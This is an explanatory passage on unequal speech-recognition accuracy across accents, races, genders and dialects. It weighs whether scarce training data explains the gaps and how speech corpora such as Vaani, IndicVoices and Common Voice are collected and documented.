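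Misidentifying the language can ruin the transcript, since Whisper writes in whatever language it has identified. In a small trial, a Singaporean playing a hotel guest spoke English, and Whisper produced a string of Malay or Indonesian words. On a test with five languages, Whisper-Small identified the right one 71.5% of the time and had a word error rate (WER) of 139%. When Feng, Tan and Pilanci replaced its language detector with one that was 97% accurate, the WER fell to 32%. The large version of Whisper, using its own detector, had 80% accuracy and a WER of 40%, so the figures for Whisper-Small don't apply to every version.

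Classifiers that identify individual people can also be less accurate for some groups than others. In *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* (2022), researchers tested a Microsoft product that matches a voice to one of up to 24 known speakers. It correctly identified white speakers 78% of the time, Latino speakers 70%, Black speakers 66% and Asian speakers 61%. The recordings contained vocal sounds but no speech, so regional pronunciation is unlikely to explain these differences.

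### From transcript to decision

A transcription error may do no harm if nothing depends on the missing word. In *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied whether such errors affect later judgements in software that gives feedback to mathematics tutors in the United States. Whisper transcribes each online session, and a classifier then labels six useful kinds of remark by the tutor, such as asking a student to explain their reasoning or to respond to a classmate's idea. Tutors and their coaches can then see how often each kind occurred.

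The study covered 18,379 utterances by 34 Black and white tutors in 88 sessions. Professional transcripts of the same sessions let the team separate Whisper's errors from the classifier's. Whisper was less accurate for Black tutors, and so was the classifier when it worked from Whisper's transcripts.

The Black tutors' teaching talk scored higher for quality than the white tutors' on the human transcripts, but not on Whisper's. If a school ranked its tutors by the Whisper-based scores, the Black tutors would lose credit for teaching well, and nobody could tell from the scores alone.

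The study shows that a gap in transcription can persist through a second stage of processing and reach the person who reads the result. It doesn't show whether worse feedback made anyone a worse tutor. It also doesn't show that anyone lost pay or a job, because the tutoring organisation uses the feedback for coaching, not evaluation.

The gap in word error rate (WER) between groups isn't enough to predict how a classifier's outputs will differ, because WER counts every deleted word equally. Suppose a tutor asks, "Why does the slope increase?" If the transcript leaves out "the", the classifier can still recognise a request for reasoning, but without "why" the question may look like a simple check of the answer. An audit of a system that feeds into decisions therefore has to compare the final outputs for each group as well as the transcripts.

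Ezema and colleagues also trained Whisper further on recordings of Black speakers, which reduced but did not eliminate the transcription gap and its effect on the feedback.

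## Does under-sampling cause the gaps?

Papers on unequal error rates often blame the training data. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), for example, states that the gaps in commercial transcription "stem primarily from training data imbalances". The full argument has four steps:

1. The badly served group is scarce in the training data.
2. Its errors fall as its data grow.
3. Scarcity outweighs the other causes of its errors.
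4. More data would therefore close the gap.

An under-sampled group can have high error rates for other reasons, and adding data from that group can reduce its errors without closing the gap. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that a group is under-sampled, that under-sampling causes its errors, and that more data would close the gap.

### Is the group scarce?

Companies rarely publish their training data, and Koenecke and colleagues couldn't inspect it for the five commercial systems they audited. The error gap between Black and white speakers persisted when both said identical phrases, so the researchers traced it to the systems' handling of sound and recommended more diverse training data. Martin and Tang (2020) later described the audit as showing a mismatch between Black speakers and the systems' training data, "namely speech of white Americans". That mismatch may well exist,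 but it was an inference rather than a finding of the audit.

The audit team also had to guess at the systems' language models, the components that predict which words are likely to follow one another. According to *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), a literature review, the team tested three public language models as stand-ins. On average, the Black speakers' wording was easier for these models to predict than the white speakers', which is evidence against word choice as the cause. But the companies may have used quite different models.

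OpenAI hasn't released Whisper's training data either. Feng, Tan and Pilanci write that the data under-represents many regional accents, and give Whisper's poor results on Malaysian-accented English as an example. Without a count of training hours by accent, explaining the errors by scarcity is circular, because the errors are also the evidence for the scarcity.

Open corpora under-sample minority accents. Metzger and colleagues cite two audits in which mainstream US English was by far the most common accent in Common Voice's English recordings. Of the 1,800 transcribed hours in VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, 29 are English in 15 European accents. Private collections probably have a similar skew, but nobody can say how large it is for a particular accent.

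### Do errors fall when a group's data grow?

The direct test is to retrain a model on different mixes of speakers. Yong and colleagues point out that few researchers have done this for accents, and that one earlier attempt didn't control the number of speakers or the hours from each.

Gender is easier to study because recordings of both women and men are plentiful. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021) trained transcription models on LibriSpeech audiobooks. Three training sets had 3,816 recordings each, with women reading 30%, 50% or 70% of them. Two single-gender sets had 2,671 recordings each. The test set had 87 recordings by 40 other speakers.

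| Training data | WER, women | WER, men |
|---|---|---|
| Men only | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| 30% women | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| 50% women | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| 70% women | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Women only | 10.9% | 12.7% |

Leaving a gender out of the training data clearly raised its error rate. Error rates were 3.8 points higher for women and 3.6 points higher for men with a model trained only on the other gender than with one trained only on their own. The mix mattered much less when each gender supplied between 30% and 70% of the recordings. Men did equally well at both ends of that range, and women did worse than men even when they supplied 70%.

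Which speakers were in the training data mattered more than the share of women. Garnerin and colleagues drew two training sets that were both half women but contained different recordings, and the overall error rate was 9.3% with one and 7.7% with the other. The remaining gap between men and women could also depend on which 40 people were in the test.

In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper's small model on 11 mixes of LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, ranging from no women to only women. Before fine-tuning, the word error rate (WER) was 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men. After fine-tuning on men alone, it was 8.5% for women and 8.4% for men, so the gap shrank from 2.6 percentage points to 0.1 without any added recordings of women. Whisper had probably already been trained on plenty of women's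 speech and instead needed more training on audiobooks.

ElGhazaly and colleagues recommend a training mix with 60–70% women, but their results are too noisy to support this. Women's WER averaged 8.6% across the five models trained on data that was less than half women, and also across the five trained on data that was more than half women. Between the 70% and 80% mixes, WER rose by more than two points for both men and women. A ten-point change in the mix is unlikely to have caused this rise, and they trained only one model per mix.

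Dialect has a stronger effect. Irish has three main dialects, Ulster, Connacht and Munster, and no spoken standard. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) removed one dialect at a time from the training data and compared the results with those from a balanced set of the same total size, about 37 hours.

| Training data | WER, Ulster | WER, Connacht | WER, Munster |
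|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 39.7% | 34.2% | 34.1% |
| No Ulster | 52.7% | 36.0% | 33.0% |
| No Connacht | 40.5% | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| No Munster | 40.5% | 38.1% | 46.2% |

Ulster and Munster speakers lost 12 to 13 points when their dialect was missing from the training data, while Connacht speakers lost only five. Connacht lies between the other two regions, and recordings from them partly made up for the missing speech. The error rates are high because the team left out a separate language model, which might have favoured one dialect.

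In *A study on the impact of region specific data on the performance*, Basu, K J and colleagues (2026) trained each model on speech from one of 25 Indian districts, then tested it on that district and on others with the same language. The error rate was lower on average for the training district in all five languages, by 3 to 6 points with wav2vec 2.0 and 1 to 10 points with Whisper's small model.

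Most of the improvement from extra training didn't require local speech. Before extra training, Whisper's word error rate on Hindi was 134%. Training on speech from a different Hindi-speaking district lowered it to 39%, and training on speech from the home district lowered it to 34%. Basu and colleagues also found that errors tended to rise with distance from the training district, but the average correlation was weak (0.21 for Whisper and 0.30 for wav2vec 2.0).

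Adding speech from a badly served group has also helped in the United States. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a dialect classifier to find recordings of African American English for further training. The error rate on African American English fell by 7.7%, and its relative gap with mainstream American English fell by 38.9%. Ezema and colleagues likewise reduced the gap in their study without eliminating it.

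There is less direct evidence for accent classifiers. The ADI-20 experiments varied the hours of each Arabic dialect but reported no scores for individual dialects. Transcription results may not apply to classifiers, because a similar neighbouring accent helps in transcription but causes confusion in classification. The classifier in *Towards spoken dialect identification of Irish* (Lonergan, Qian and colleagues, 2023) identified Ulster speech 94% of the time, although Ulster is the dialect that transcription systems handle worst. Its overall accuracy was only 73%, because it confused Connacht with Munster.

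### Recordings, transcripts and grammar

The racial gap in the United States has at least three other possible causes. One is recording quality. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) re-examined the collection that supplied the Black speakers in Koenecke and colleagues' audit. They attribute errors on it to both dialect and recording quality. They call this problem "confounding by provenance" because where an interview was recorded affects both how people speak and how the recording sounds. Adding more speakers to the training data would fix only part of this problem.

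Another possible cause is the reference transcript, the human version treated as correct. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts of African American English* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of speech. When one human transcript was scored against another, as a machine's output would be, the word error rate (WER) was about 10% to 20%. Most of the differences that could be classified came from filler words, false starts and grammar. A machine's WER could change by about five percentage points depending on which human transcript was the reference.

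In its style guide, the transcription company Rev tells transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". For African American English, these aims can conflict. A model trained on transcripts that standardise a speaker's grammar will learn to standardise it too, and adding more recordings transcribed the same way will reinforce this. But Heuser and colleagues didn't make the same comparison for white speakers, so we can't tell from their results how much of the racial gap comes from transcription style. Transcription style is unlikely to explain the gap on identical phrases.

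Grammar can also cause recognition errors directly. In African American English, "be" can mark a habitual action, as in "they be working late". Martin and Tang found that Google's system and DeepSpeech, an open system, recognised this "be" less reliably than other uses of the word. Scarce data is partly to blame here too, since a language model trained on few examples of the construction will favour other wordings. But the shortage is in the training text, so adding written examples might help as much as adding voices.

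### Sounds in a different place, or more scattered

Some groups' speech may also be harder for an encoder to represent. The encoder turns each instance of a phoneme (a sound that distinguishes words, such as the vowel in "pen") into a vector. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* describes two kinds of error in these vectors. In systematic error, one group's vectors for a phoneme cluster in a different place from everyone else's. In random error, they cluster in the same place but are more scattered.

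Suppose a single number represents the vowel. For most speakers, "pen" averages 0 and "pin" averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model puts the boundary at 1. It then gets about 2% of these vowels wrong. Two other groups have much higher error rates:

| Group's vowels | Errors with the original boundary | Errors with the group's own best boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Both shifted up by 0.8 | 17% | 2% |
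| Same averages, twice the standard deviation | 16% | 16% |

The error rates with the original boundary are almost the same, so an ordinary audit couldn't distinguish the two problems. Training on recordings of the group would fix the errors on the shifted vowels by moving the boundary to 1.8, but it would fix those on the scattered vowels only if it also improved the encoder.

A probe can separate the two. It is a very simple classifier, here a single layer, trained to identify phonemes from the vectors of a frozen encoder. The researchers trained some probes on one group and others on a balanced mix with the same total number of speakers, then tested them on new speakers. If systematic error is the main problem, a probe trained on one group should identify that group's phonemes more accurately than a probe trained on the mix.

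Training a probe only on one group's speech rarely helped that group. Across six encoders, probes trained on a balanced mix of speakers were almost always the best overall. Asian and Latino speakers gained slightly from their own probes in many layers, though the gains were not significant in every model. African American speakers and children gained nothing from theirs. In the later layers, where phoneme recognition was best, the same groups did best and worst whichever speakers the probe was trained on.

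To measure scatter directly, the researchers took 30 examples of each phoneme from each speaker and calculated how far each example was from its three nearest neighbours. Vectors were more scattered for children than for adults, and for African American speakers than for white ones. By the final layers, they were also more scattered for Asian and Latino speakers than for other Americans. Phonemes with more scatter had lower accuracy. The researchers conclude that both kinds of error occur but random error is probably the greater obstacle.

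The evidence on ethnicity is thin because only 98 speakers had an ethnicity label. Software marked the start and end of each phoneme, and if it was less precise for some groups, their vectors would look more scattered than they really were. A broad label such as "Asian" can also cover several accents with different shifts, so a probe trained on the whole group might not help any of them.

Under-sampling may also cause random error. An encoder may produce scattered vectors for some voices because its pretraining data included few like them. Fixing that would take a different pretraining corpus, which is much more work than adding a few hours of labelled speech.

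### Where in a model the gap appears

Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, trained a separate transcription probe on each layer of eight encoders. Gaps between speaker groups appeared in the first layer and were close to their largest in the layers that gave the best transcripts, with non-native speakers and children doing worst. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because error rates can't differ much between groups when a layer produces gibberish for everyone.

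Further training for transcription lowered the error rates but left gaps of similar size. A method that trains the encoder to discard information about the speaker's identity from its final layers had the same result. A developer who starts from a public encoder may therefore inherit a gap that ordinary further training won't remove.

An encoder pretrained on 7,000 hours of French and no English showed the same pattern in its gap between native and non-native speakers of English as the other encoders. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the scarcity argument, because a shortage of non-native English in pretraining can't explain the pattern when native English was missing too. Herron and colleagues suggest that some groups may be inherently harder to model.

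The probes could have introduced some of the gap if most of the English recordings they learned from came from native speakers. Children may also be scarce in both French and English corpora. Even so, the result makes it harder to attribute the gap to the accents missing from one pretraining corpus.

### Do language models make the gap worse?

Some newer transcription systems, including Qwen3-ASR, use a large language model to write the transcript. Because these models learn mostly from standard written English, they might "correct" other varieties. Ginjala and colleagues, whose nine systems included five of this kind, conclude that these models don't widen the ethnic gap on Fair-Speech, based on the ratio between the worst and best of seven ethnic groups. Comparing only Black and White speakers gives a different picture:

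| System | Large language model? | WER, White | WER, Black | Black/White ratio | Worst/best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | No | 26.3% | 41.6% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | No | 10.5% | 18.6% | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | No | 9.4% | 10.2% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Granite 8B | Yes | 7.6% | 12.1% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Canary-Qwen | Yes | 4.9% | 11.7% | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Yes | 2.8% | 8.5% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

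All five systems with a large language model had a higher Black/White error ratio than Whisper large-v3, so the benchmark doesn't rule out that language models widen the gap. Whisper's ratio is low largely because it did poorly on White speakers, so the low ratio doesn't make it the better system for Black speakers. The benchmark also shows that a gap can arise without a language model, since wav2vec 2.0 has none and still had a gap.

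Design choices other than sampling also affect error rates. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 19.0% on Indian-accented English, compared with 13.2% for the smaller medium model. Half of the larger model's errors were inserted words, many of them in loops of repeated phrases. It also transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A shortage of Indian English in the training data can't easily explain why the larger model in the same family did worse.

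Ginjala and colleagues think the main cause of unequal accuracy across accents is how much a system compresses the audio before the language model receives it. Among three systems of about the same size, the ratio between the worst and best accents was 1.8 with low compression, 2.0 with medium and 3.3 with high. However, a different company built each system, and the researchers acknowledge they can't separate the effects of design from those of training data.

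### Would more data close the gap?

*Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Roll and Graham, 2025) compared ten models on more than 300 varieties of English. It reports that the relative gap between second-language and native speakers generally widened as models grew larger and better at native English. With Whisper's smallest model, the word error rate was 244% higher for second-language speakers than for native speakers. With the medium model, it was 504% higher.

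Those percentages average over different collections, and some of the second-language speakers were taking language tests while some of the native speakers were reading in a laboratory. The Speech Accent Archive gives a fairer comparison because everyone reads the same paragraph:

| Whisper model | WER, native | WER, second-language | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 points | 3.3 |
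| Base | 2.5% | 9.4% | 6.9 points | 3.8 |
| Small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 points | 4.3 |
| Medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 points | 4.6 |
| Large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 points | 4.7 |

The ratio still rises, but the absolute gap shrinks by 60%. The error rate for second-language speakers fell from about one word in eight to one in 24, a large benefit even though native speakers gained proportionally more. The ratio doesn't always rise, either. In Nvidia's Canary family, it was 4.2 for the smallest model and 1.7 for one about five times as large.

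Roll and Graham varied model size but didn't add second-language speech to the training data, so their results don't show whether adding it would close the gap. The results do suggest that larger models alone won't close it. Adding more data in general may not close it either, because, as Metzger and colleagues point out, a corpus can gain hours and languages without gaining minority accents.

The Irish experiments come closer to a real test. Lonergan and colleagues started with 16 hours of each dialect, plus five hours of non-native speech, and added 30 hours of one dialect or of all three:

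| Added speech | WER, Ulster | WER, Munster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 30.7% | 6.7 points |
| 30 hours of Ulster | 31.0% | 25.8% | 5.2 points |
| 30 hours of Munster | 34.5% | 23.6% | 10.9 points |
| 30 hours of each dialect | 26.3% | 20.0% | 6.3 points |

Nearly tripling every dialect's data cut errors by 11 points for both groups and left the gap almost unchanged. The gap was twice as large when the extra hours went to Munster as when they went to Ulster. Even with almost three times as much speech as Munster, Ulster still had the higher error rate. One reason is that Munster speakers also benefited from the Ulster recordings. The added speech came from conversational broadcasts, but Lonergan and colleagues designed the test around read speech, so adding more read speech from Ulster might have improved the results more.

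Leaving a group out of the training data raises its errors, sometimes by more than ten points, and adding its speech usually lowers them. But the evidence doesn't show that scarcity is the main cause of the gap in any commercial system, and equal hours don't guarantee equal errors. Developers can test how much scarcity matters in their own system with two training runs, one that adds speech from the badly served group and one that adds the same number of hours from a well-served group. If the badly served group's errors fall by about the same amount in both runs, the system needed more data in general, and recruiting more speakers from that group is unlikely to narrow the gap much.

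## Collecting speech where coverage is thin

When a test shows that a region needs more speech of its own, someone has to decide how many people to record there. Suppose a project can afford 100 speakers, and 90% of the population lives in one region and 10% in another. Assume that each region's error rate depends only on how many of its own speakers the project records:

error for a region = 1 / √(speakers from that region)

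| Speakers (large/small region) | Error, large region | Error, small region | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 10.5% | 31.6% | 12.6% |
| 81/19 | 11.1% | 22.9% | 12.3% |
| 50/50 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

The 81/19 split gives the lowest average error, so even a developer who cares only about the average should give the small region a share of the speakers nearly twice its share of the population. This is because adding a few speakers reduces error far more in a region with ten speakers than in one with ninety. With this learning curve, the best number of speakers from each region is proportional to its population to the power of 2/3. The large region has nine times as many people, so it should have 9^(2/3), or about 4.3, times as many speakers.

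A developer who wants equal error rates, or the lowest error in the worst-served region, should choose the 50/50 split. The 90/10 split isn't the best training set for any of these aims, but it suits a test set for measuring overall accuracy.

A flatter learning curve moves the best split closer to the population's. If errors fell with the number of speakers to the power of 0.2, as in the skin-image data described earlier, the best split would be 86/14. The best split also depends on cost. If speakers in the small region cost twice as much to recruit, the same budget is best spent on about 77 people from the large region and 11 from the small one. If a corpus already has 90 speakers from one region and 10 from the other, the next 11 should all come from the small region.

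### District by district in India

India's Project Vaani comes close to dividing its recordings equally among districts. Its sampling frame is a list of districts, and it aims for about 200 hours of speech from most of those it covers. In *VAANI*, Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe 31,255 hours from 158,441 people in 165 districts, an average of about 960 people per district and 12 minutes per person. The project requires at least 800 speakers per district, balanced by gender, and limits each person to 15 minutes.

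Participants look at photographs and describe them in the language they use at home. This lets people who can't read take part, and it works for languages that are rarely written. Local coordinators travel around each district to find speakers and check identity documents to confirm that each person is native to the postcode in the records.

These checks make the place labels unusually reliable, but they also exclude people. Someone who moved to Mumbai as a child may not count as a native even after decades there. Local reviewers also judge whether a speaker sounds as if they come from the district. This can catch a false address, but it could also remove a local with an unusual accent, the kind of speaker a classifier's training data should include.

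Vaani's largest gap is geographical, since the corpus covers only 165 of India's roughly 800 districts. It includes 105 languages, but most of the recorded hours are in a few major ones. All speakers are aged 20 to 70, so the corpus can't help with the high error rates for children.

Vaani hires transcribers from the same district as the speakers. Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Vaani Benchmark V1.0*, built a Hindi test set this way, with three independent transcripts of every recording. Even after the team standardised the punctuation and markup, the three transcripts differed for about three-quarters of the recordings. The average word error rate of ten systems was 24.8% when scored against one transcript and 17.8% when a word could match any of the three. Accepting more transcripts can only lower the error rate, but the team also checked 242 of the combined references by ear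 and found 241 of them correct. The test set has 1,062 speakers from 102 districts, or about ten per district, which is too few to compare districts reliably.

IndicVoices, a separate project, starts from the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Javed, Nawale and colleagues (2024), in *IndicVoices*, aimed to cover 60–80% of the districts where each language is the main one. They also set minimum quotas for speakers; for example, each of four age groups and four education levels had to make up at least 15% of the speakers. The collection had 16,237 speakers from 145 districts in 2024. By December 2025 it had 51,000 speakers from over 400 districts, according to AIKosh's *IndicVoices*, a page on an Indian government data portal.

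IndicVoices records fewer people per district than Vaani but for longer, with a target of 100–150 speakers and at least 20 minutes from each. Javed and colleagues would have liked four or five times as many speakers, but they pay each one half a day's wage, so shorter sessions with more people would have multiplied the cost. The first few minutes of a session also go on icebreaker questions, which everyone answers similarly.

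The earlier formula for the uncertainty about an accent's average shows how to weigh these costs. If recruiting a speaker costs F and each recording costs c, the best number of recordings per person is

m = √((F / c) × (W / B))

where W is the variance among one speaker's recordings and B is the variance between speakers. If W and B are equal and recruiting someone costs as much as making 100 recordings, the project should make ten recordings per person. A transcription system also needs a wide range of words, which is a reason to record for longer.

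Javed and colleagues found false ages and genders in the records, some entered deliberately to meet diversity quotas. Several people sometimes recorded under one speaker ID, and one person sometimes used several IDs. Using several IDs can put the same voice in both the training and test data of a supposedly speaker-disjoint split. The team began asking participants for a short video, which staff compared with the recordings and then deleted. Women who didn't want to be filmed could make a live call to a female staff member instead.

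IndicVoices has good records but still leaves out many people. It covers only the 22 official languages, skips about 40% of the districts for Hindi and Urdu, and doesn't record a language in districts where only a minority speak it.

The pay can also be criticised. Participants gave written consent after staff explained the purpose, and they received the local rate for half a day's work for sessions of one to four hours. But the licence lets any company use the recordings commercially, so speakers get one payment for recordings that others can profit from indefinitely. The best reply is that open data lets universities and small local firms build tools for languages that large companies neglect. This benefits the public as a whole, but the speakers may see little of it.

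### Volunteers and personal contacts

Mozilla's Common Voice relies on volunteers and has no sampling frame, which makes it cheap to expand. In December 2025 it had 38,932 hours of scripted speech in 289 languages, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*. The English collection had 99,724 speakers by March 2026, and Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists how many reported each accent. Some of the figures are:

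| Accent | Speakers | Clips | Clips per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,918 | 572,552 | 52 |
| England | 3,419 | 203,338 | 59 |
| India and South Asia | 3,011 | 152,535 | 51 |
| Scotland | 267 | 68,091 | 255 |
| Ireland | 266 | 11,204 | 42 |
| Wales | 119 | 3,032 | 25 |
| West Indies and Bermuda | 74 | 1,161 | 16 |
| South Atlantic islands | 9 | 332 | 37 |

Scotland and Ireland have almost the same number of speakers, but Scotland has six times as many clips, probably because a few Scots recorded thousands each. More than three-quarters of all speakers chose none of the listed accents, so the true coverage could be quite different.

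How much speech volunteers record in a language depends heavily on who organises the effort. Catalan had 2,045 hours in Common Voice in 2022, far more than most languages with many more speakers. Mozilla's *Common Voice dataset tops 20,000 hours* (2022) credits a campaign by the Catalan government and a supercomputing centre in Barcelona. Pashto grew even faster, from 1.5 hours in mid-2023 to 2,769 in December 2025, but contributions were very uneven. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.941 for Pashto contributors, where 0 means that everyone contributed equally and 1 means that one person contributed everything. Only about a third of the Pashto hours had passed Common Voice's checks.

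A recruitment drive can also collect almost nothing from some regions where a language is spoken. *TutlAit v1* (2026) describes a collection of speech in Moroccan Tamazight, a Berber language, made from volunteers' recordings and clips from films and broadcasts. Of its 13,384 files, 74% are in the Atlas variety and only 22, about three minutes of speech, are from the Rif in the north.

Small teams often start with people they know. For *RegSpeech12*, Hassan, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected over 100 hours of spontaneous Bengali from 12 regions of Bangladesh. They chose districts partly because they were far apart, so the dialects would differ, and partly because the team had contacts there who could help. Local collectors made the recordings because the team worried that people would soften their accents in front of outsiders.

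This approach produced natural speech from places that larger Bengali corpora had neglected, but the amounts vary widely by region. Sylhet has 77 recorded conversations, Noakhali 12 and Cumilla 9. A developer who held out a fifth of the Cumilla recordings for testing would have about two to test on. Rajshahi, which Hassan and colleagues list among the regions with distinctive speech, isn't in the corpus. They report at least 394 speakers, but the number is uncertain because that total adds 357 individuals to 37 clips of several people talking.

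### Finding the worst-served speakers first

A company with an existing system can look for the people it serves worst and then collect more of their speech. Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon tried this in 2022 with recordings from a voice assistant. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* compared two ways to find these speakers.

The first used US ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category, and selected the category on which the system was least confident. That category covered 431 of about 41,700 ZIP codes and 0.8% of speakers. The word error rate there was 42% higher than elsewhere.

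The second method grouped customers by voice instead of location, using software to convert each voice into a vector and sort the vectors into 50 clusters of similar-sounding speakers. The five clusters on which the system was least confident contained 10% of speakers and had a word error rate 65% higher than the rest. Grouping by voice therefore revealed a larger gap affecting more people than the first method did, although the two methods used different datasets. But the researchers didn't know what the speakers in those clusters had in common, so recruiting more people like them would be harder than advertising in a ZIP code.

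The team then raised the 431 ZIP codes' share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%, using transcripts produced by a stronger model. Word errors there fell by 5%, and the relative gap shrank from 56.3% to 46.2%. The starting gap is larger than 42% because this experiment used a different model. Nearly a quarter of the reduction came from a 1.6% rise in errors for everyone else.

Giving the model an input that showed whether a recording came from one of the 431 ZIP codes narrowed the gap more than adding data did, to 38.5%. Combining the two methods did not narrow it further. Dheram and colleagues suspect that ZIP codes were too crude a way to identify the group's speech. When they trained a classifier to recognise that speech, it confidently assigned only 40% of the extra recordings to the group. Much of the added data may therefore have come from people whose speech the system already recognised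 well.

Amazon relied on ZIP codes because it didn't have its customers' demographic details. Asking for them can raise legal problems, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This makes it hard to label a large training corpus by ethnicity, but a developer can measure a gap between groups without labelling the corpus. Herron and colleagues calculated that about 35 speakers per group are enough to detect a large gap. A company could pay that many people per group to record a test set, as was done for Fair-Speech, and ask for their explicit consent.

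Later work has tested whether it is worth choosing new recordings by subgroup. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, in *Divergence-aware Approaches to Mitigate Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models*, used classifiers that work out what a spoken command is asking for. They held back part of the training data and searched for the combinations of attributes with the lowest accuracy, such as young men in noisy places. They then added held-back recordings from the two worst combinations and compared this with other ways of choosing:

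| How they chose extra recordings | English accuracy | Worst subgroup's shortfall | Italian accuracy | Worst subgroup's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 91.6% | 70 points | 73.8% | 48 points |
| At random | 92.6% | 52 points | 75.3% | 47 points |
| From the worst clusters of similar sounds | 89.8% | 47 points | 74.1% | 45 points |
| By the model's errors | 95.7% | 48 points | 77.1% | 47 points |
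| From the worst subgroups | 96.6% | 41 points | 77.4% | 32 points |

In English, adding data at random produced much of the improvement, so part of the problem was just a lack of data. In Italian, random additions barely helped the worst subgroup, while targeted additions cut the gap between its accuracy and the overall accuracy by a third.

The subgroups combined factors such as speaking speed, noise and type of command, so the results may not carry over to regional accents. The researchers took their extra recordings from a corpus they already had, whereas a developer who finds that a classifier does worst on older Welsh speakers still has to find more of them to record. It makes sense to confirm the gap on new speakers before paying for a larger collection.

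### Can synthetic voices fill the gap?

Altering existing recordings costs much less than recording new speakers. Koudounas and colleagues also tried changing the speed and pitch of recordings from the worst subgroups and adding noise. With the full English training set, this raised accuracy from 93.4% to 98.5% and cut the worst subgroup's shortfall from 53 points to 28. It probably worked so well because some of those subgroups were defined by speed and noise, which software can easily imitate. As the researchers point out, it adds no new linguistic or demographic diversity.

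Speech synthesis can also generate accents. *Accent Vector* (2026) gives synthetic speech a foreign accent without using any recordings of accented speech. But for each accent, its developers trained on one "representative" dialect of the speaker's native language. The Spanish accent comes from speakers in Spain and excludes Latin Americans, and the Hindi accent comes from speakers in areas associated with Standard Hindi. This makes each accent more consistent, but a model trained on the output would not be exposed to the regional variation that thin corpora already lack.

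Voice conversion improved the accent classifiers described earlier, but it needs original recordings from people with the accent. Synthetic speech can therefore supplement recordings of 20 Welsh speakers, but it can't replace them. Test sets should also use real speech, because if the synthesiser gets an accent wrong, a model trained on its output could score well on synthetic Welsh accents and still misclassify real Welsh speakers.

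### What to document

Anyone who uses a corpus needs to know how many speakers it has from each place and how evenly those speakers contributed. The Common Voice page is a good model because it lists speakers and clips for every accent. It would be more useful if it also gave the effective number of speakers and the number of men and women within each accent. 78% of the English speakers in Common Voice have no recorded gender.

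Speech datasets should report recording conditions alongside speaker counts. Project Vaani notes the make and model of each phone but doesn't list them among the details released with the recordings. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to check whether speakers in one district mostly used one kind of phone.

Speech taken from the internet is often harder to document. *WenetSpeech-Min* (2026) describes about 10,000 hours of Minnan, a Chinese variety, from online platforms. Around 1,500 of those hours have no recorded source, and more than half of the rest is drama, so a developer should expect actors' speech rather than ordinary conversation.

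Documentation should also explain how each speaker got their label. For *Sagalee*, a corpus of the Ethiopian language Oromo, 283 speakers chose a dialect from a list according to where they were born. *Sagalee* (2025) explains that there were no widely accepted dialect categories. This is reasonable, but a classifier trained on these labels learns to predict birthplace, and some speakers may have grown up elsewhere. Vaani also records where people have lived and for how long, so researchers can test other definitions later.

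Place labels can also go out of date. In July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces and cities into 34, as *ViDia2Std* (2026) notes. The accent classifier in *ViP-VL* (2026) still uses the old 63. Its F1 is 57% on those labels and 93% on three broad regions. If a new corpus records only the new provinces, researchers won't be able to match its speakers to the old ones. Recording the town or village as well avoids this.

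The speakers missing from a dataset may be the most useful thing to document. A list of speaker counts by region should include regions where no one was recorded, along with any age groups, minority languages or recent migrants that the recruitment rules excluded. Otherwise a user may assume that a label such as "Bengali" covers everyone who speaks the language.

However, detailed records can reveal who the speakers are. Common Voice has nine English speakers from the South Atlantic, a label that covers the Falkland Islands and Saint Helena. In such small communities, a listener might recognise a speaker by voice alone, and knowing their age and gender would make it easier. Vaani replaces names with anonymous IDs, but it releases postcodes and residential histories, which could identify someone in a small village. Pulikodan and colleagues also warn that criminals could use the recordings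 to clone voices.

Common Voice forbids users from trying to identify speakers, but this rule is hard to enforce once people have downloaded the files. A safer arrangement is to publish the counts for each place and a broad location for each speaker, and give the exact details only to approved researchers. This makes independent audits slower, but people in small communities would otherwise bear most of the risk of being identified.

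### Profiling and community control

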